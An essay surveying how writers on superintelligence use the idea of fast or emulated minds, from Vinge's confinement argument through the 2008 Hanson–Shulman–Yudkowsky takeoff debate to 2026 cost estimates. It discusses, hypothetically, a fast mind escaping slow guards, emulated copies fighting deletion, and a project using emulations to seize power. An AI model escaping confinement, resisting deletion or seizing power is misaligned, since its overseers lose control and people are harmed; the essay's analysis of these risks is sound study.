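Hanson asked what a competitive economy would do with emulations. Writers on superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human's, have mostly used the idea of fast minds for narrower purposes. Some of their arguments work only if people actually build an emulation, while others work as long as one is physically possible.

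### Guards who think too slowly

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the idea of a fast mind to answer Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with little access to outside data, by masters who think "one million times slower than you". He had little doubt that the readers would find a way out within some years of their own time. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity".

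At a millionfold speedup, the prisoner can do ten years of planning in just over five minutes of the guards' time. At a thousandfold speedup, the same planning takes less than four days, which is still short, so the argument does not depend on the larger figure. The argument does assume that the prisoner has enough information to plan with. If a guard takes ten seconds to type a sentence, a prisoner running a million times faster waits nearly four months for it. The prisoner would have years to think about very little evidence, and would have to rely mostly on what it already knew about people and locks.

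Any human-level program could be the prisoner if it ran fast enough, not only a copied brain. Vinge also thought speed was the less important way to surpass people. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

### Designers who speed themselves up

Fast minds that design computers might make themselves faster still. According to Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of such arguments, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this "speed explosion" in 1985. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a very short version on the Extropians mailing list. Its main step is that computer power doubles every two subjective years, once the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that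 takes six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After four years the speed would be infinite. It would pass a million times human speed at the twentieth doubling, about two minutes before the four years were up. That doubling would take about two minutes, in which someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If manufacturing instead adds a fixed three months to each generation, twenty doublings take nine years and the speed never becomes infinite, though it still doubles about every three months until it reaches physical limits.

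Hanson (1996) replied on the list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling. In a 1998 message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant a similar passage in one of his essays to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He still thought the passage was pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and increases in intelligence.

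Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but argues that speed could still go far beyond the human level because it is "unlikely that human processing is even close to the limits". The calculations about heat, wires and light support this claim. The explosion can run for 20 doublings if physics allows a millionfold speedup, but only ten if the limit is a thousandfold.

### Emulation as a premise, a route and an example

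Chalmers's own use of emulation has nothing to do with speed. He wants to show that there will be human-level AI, and one of his arguments has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- "We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long)."
- If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He judges intelligence by behaviour, so he can leave open whether the emulation is conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks brains rely on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that, if so, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes.

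The second premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. That may be true in principle, but even Drexler's computer would need more power than the Sun produces to follow every molecule in a brain. There must therefore be a model that leaves out most of the detail, and people must be able to find it. The steady progress of biology, which Chalmers also cites, is better evidence for this. Even if people do build an emulation, a copy of an average person is no better than that person at designing minds, so he needs further premises to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

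In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presented emulation as one of five routes to superintelligence, along with programmed AI, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better-organised groups of people. He argued that having several routes should raise our confidence that one of them will work, so losing emulation would weaken his case only a little. He was fairly sure that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because some of the technologies it needs did not exist. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his chapter on AI and uploads, refers readers to the 2008 roadmap for the details of emulation.

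In the next chapter he defines speed superintelligence and writes that its simplest example "would be a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware". The emulation only illustrates the definition, so a reader who is sure that nobody will ever scan a brain can still understand what it would be like to compete with such a mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely even less on emulation in their 2025 book. They compare transistors with nerve impulses only to argue that thinking can be faster than it is in humans. They expect dangerous AI to come from machine learning, so their warning does not depend on whether anyone can emulate a brain.

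| Argument | What it requires | What remains without molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: confinement fails | Someone builds a fast human-level mind of any kind | The argument, perhaps with a slower prisoner |
| Solomonoff and the early Yudkowsky: speed explosion | Someone builds human-level AI, and chips can still get much faster | Fewer doublings |
| Chalmers: human-level AI will exist | People become able to build an emulation, at any speed | The argument, if slicing can read out a brain |
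| Bostrom: a route to superintelligence | People can build an emulation | The same |
| Bostrom: an example of speed superintelligence | Physics permits a fast emulation | The definition, with less extreme examples |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: no ceiling at human speed | Physics permits fast thought, copied or not | Nearly everything, since transistors already exist |

### The 2008 dispute over a sudden takeoff

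In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating on Overcoming Bias whether AI would "foom", or rise suddenly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Hanson offered emulations as a test case, and Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the risks of advanced AI, joined in. For the sake of argument, Hanson assumed that someone builds an emulation before any other human-level AI exists.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) thought the leading project was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. It would quickly make its emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper, but further improvements would be harder. It would start selling them once they cost less than the wages of some profession, though regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. The leader might make trillions of dollars, and the world economy would grow much faster, but nobody would take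 over the world, because know-how leaks. He argued that humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, while the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could copy them.

Shulman thought the leader would have something better to do with its emulations than sell them. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), he pointed out that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, a project with a few thousand researchers can have millions. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

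ds/dt = h × e(s)

More research raises e, which puts more researchers to work. Shulman wrote that with ten times the hardware needed for steady growth, an explosion would begin immediately.

His equation supports a slightly different conclusion. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times sooner but doesn't change the shape of the curve. If efficiency had been doubling every two years, it would now double about every ten weeks. The shape depends on how e responds to research. If e grows in proportion to s, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If e grows only with the square root of s, efficiency rises by the same amount each month, and if e grows with the square of s, it becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody in the exchange had data to show which was closest to the truth. Even regular doubling could be alarming, though. A government that gave the project a thousand times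 as much hardware would shorten a doubling time of two years to less than 18 hours, if the research needed only researchers and computers.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". If the leading project can rent out an emulation for $100 an hour, using it for research instead costs the project $100 an hour in lost income, even if running it costs only $5 an hour. Yudkowsky answered that the project gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson is right as long as the project could rent out every emulation at the full price. But a secret project can't rent them out openly, and a million new workers in one profession would drive down its wages, so the cost of using an emulation for research could fall towards $5 an hour. The dispute depends on whether the project would rent out its emulations early, as Hanson expected, or wait.

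Shulman expected governments to make that decision. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A state could scan people it trusted, test their copies for loyalty and restore them from saved versions if their values changed. Hanson compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and argued that emulation was a way to cut costs, quite unlike nuclear weapons. Shulman replied that peace was possible, but would take either treaties with inspections or trust in the leading developer.

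Shulman also raised a problem for Hanson's scenario, in which copies work for bare subsistence. Suppose a company runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, but copies of Bob, who knows a newer programming language, become cheaper. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, and eviction means deletion. If they fight back, the owners of capital may lose everything. If they accept deletion, emulations are obedient enough for one project to use them to seize power. Hanson replied that hunters would once have found farming repugnant, and farmers would have found industry repugnant, but the groups that adopted them won. He also thinks an emulation might regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party. This suggests another answer, since an emulation could accept such an end without obeying every order.

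Yudkowsky called the emulations themselves "just more of the same but faster". But he thought anyone who could make them a thousand times more efficient, without driving them insane, could also make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that the early efficiency gains would come from removing unnecessary detail from the first model. That is easier than improving a mind, although engineers would still have to find out which detail is unnecessary.

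The economist James Miller doubted that the first emulation would be fast. He suggested in his contribution to the exchange that it might take ten seconds to simulate one second of thought, on hardware worth billions of dollars that its builders would rent for a thousand hours. People would then have years of warning before emulations became cheap, but Miller feared that governments would spend those years racing each other.

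One of Shulman's challenges to Hanson depended on speed more than the others did. He asked whether someone could fail to build superhuman AI within a month if they could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. Studying that fast would require a speedup of about 110,000 times, and the copies would need as much computing as a billion emulations running at human speed.

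### From fast thought to fast progress

These scenarios assume that faster thinking brings faster progress. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution because they can ask "what if" in their heads, while evolution has to try out every design in the real world. Minds that run such simulations even faster should speed up progress again. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes the objection that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. This shows that progress can accelerate for other reasons, such as larger populations or the invention of writing, but not that faster brains would have made no difference.

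Simulation works only when people know the rules, though, and Drexler had already accepted in 1986 that fast minds would sometimes have to wait for experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) provides a detailed example, because its author estimates how long it would take to emulate a human if superintelligent AI already existed. The AI could trace neurons through images and plan experiments almost immediately. Three slow steps would remain:

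| Step | Time | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons behave and change with experience | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each attempt involves a scan, an emulation and a comparison with behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

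The steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is between seven and twenty months. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience seven months as almost 600 years. Money can shorten only some of the steps. Scanning a brain in a year takes about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months takes about four times as many, but extra microscopes do not make chemicals soak into tissue faster. Simulating the molecules could replace many of the experiments on neurons, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

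The times are rough guesses, and a superintelligence might find a shortcut that the author has missed. The slow steps would limit the acceleration, but work that would otherwise take decades would still take only about a year.

Fast minds could also choose work that involves less waiting. Shulman suggested that emulations could write books, music and games and sell them online, without waiting for regulators to approve emulated workers. Software research doesn't require a laboratory, but its experiments still take computer time. If an experiment occupies a data centre for a week, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human waits 19 subjective years for the result. The emulated researcher may also need to run on the same processors as the experiment.

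Manufacturing is harder to speed up than thinking. Shulman supposed that automated nanotechnology could double its manufacturing capacity in well under a week, so his takeoff scenario depends more on molecular manufacturing than the arguments about thinking do. Without molecular manufacturing, fast minds could still design better factories and robots, but they would have to start with existing mines, power stations and machine tools, and with the people who own and run them.

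### What machine learning changed

In 2010 Chalmers thought that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. Copying a brain was one way to avoid having to find them. Machine learning is another, because developers train a network on examples until it can do the task instead of writing the algorithm themselves. People arguing that human-level AI is possible can now point to what trained systems already do, so they no longer need emulation as a premise.

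Emulation also looks likely to come later than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, guessed that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He assumed that researchers would first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He also warned that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also expects AGI to come first, probably within five to ten years.

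The same author estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Memory accounts for most of this, because the model's synapses take up three to five petabytes and each processor holds 80 gigabytes. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 processors, so the author's central figure of 20,000 assumes some compression.

Such an emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the processors have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds. With 20,000 processors, updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, less time than the neurons alone need. Adding processors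 would help only until message delays became the limit, by about a hundred times human speed.

According to the 2026 post, the world's AI hardware will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of the year, enough for 2,000 emulations if it did nothing else. In the 2008 exchange, Shulman had imagined many millions. An hour of an emulation's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled human. Better hardware or a simpler brain model could reduce the cost enormously, and these figures are not evidence that fast emulations are physically impossible. But cheaper computing would also help other AI, and the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could already run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

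Some people hope that emulations could still make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Developers might copy trusted people to supervise AI, enhance an emulated person step by step into a superintelligence with human values, or study an emulation to learn what human values are. The post casts doubt on all three, partly because emulations would be expensive and arrive late. Small chemical changes can also alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, so a slightly inaccurate model might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Emulated supervisors would also need to learn over weeks or months, and most current brain models leave out learning.

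The author thinks emulations might matter only if AI development halted worldwide for long enough for people to build them. He puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would also be useful, at about 1 per cent, though this is little more than a guess. His argument depends mostly on AI arriving before emulations, so emulation would deserve another look if AI progress stalled for thirty years.

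Schons values emulation for other reasons. He sees it as a scientific tool for finding out how brains solve problems, and as a way to run some experiments on a computer before trying them in living brains, for example in mental health research.

### Whether the research could do harm

More worryingly, research on emulation could speed up dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) accepts that a complete and accurate human emulation would be very helpful, because an emulated person would begin with human values and might become capable enough to prevent a catastrophe. But it argues that researchers would have to succeed with parts of the brain first. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, AI developers could take a model of how the cortex learns, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The resulting AI would have much of a brain's ability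 without the parts that make people decent.

The post's author thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects would end up in that range. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse, because training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be human in every respect. Keeping the project secret until it was finished would be very difficult, because the work would take many people many years. A model that could not learn might be safer, but the author thinks it would behave like a person for only a minute or so and be about as useful as a language model.

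One commenter agrees about projects that aim at a whole emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. Tens of thousands of papers already cover the cortex, and a wiring map would show little about how it learns because the map is a snapshot. The commenter is more interested in the deeper regions that produce basic drives such as loneliness and compassion, because understanding them might help people build AI with good motives. Those regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a wiring map could show which groups to study first.

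Another commenter prefers emulation to other approaches because researchers can check their progress. They can compare an emulated mouse with real mice, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a superintelligent AI shares human values. The post's author replies that while careful researchers moved on from mice to monkeys, someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it. The commenter also argues that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. In the commenter's view, that progress will produce superintelligence anyway if governments allow it, and emulation becomes the safest thing to fund if they ban it. The post's author answers that emulation research would then undermine the ban by producing the kind of knowledge it was meant to stop.

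Both the hope and the fear assume that brains can do something important that trained AI systems cannot. If AI developers soon get that ability by other means, they will have little to learn from a brain model, and an emulated person will have little to offer as a protector. The author concedes that AI seems to have gained little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to the slow progress of neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates the danger, finding that $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. That is an average over many possible outcomes, so it allows for a small chance of a discovery that matters a great deal.
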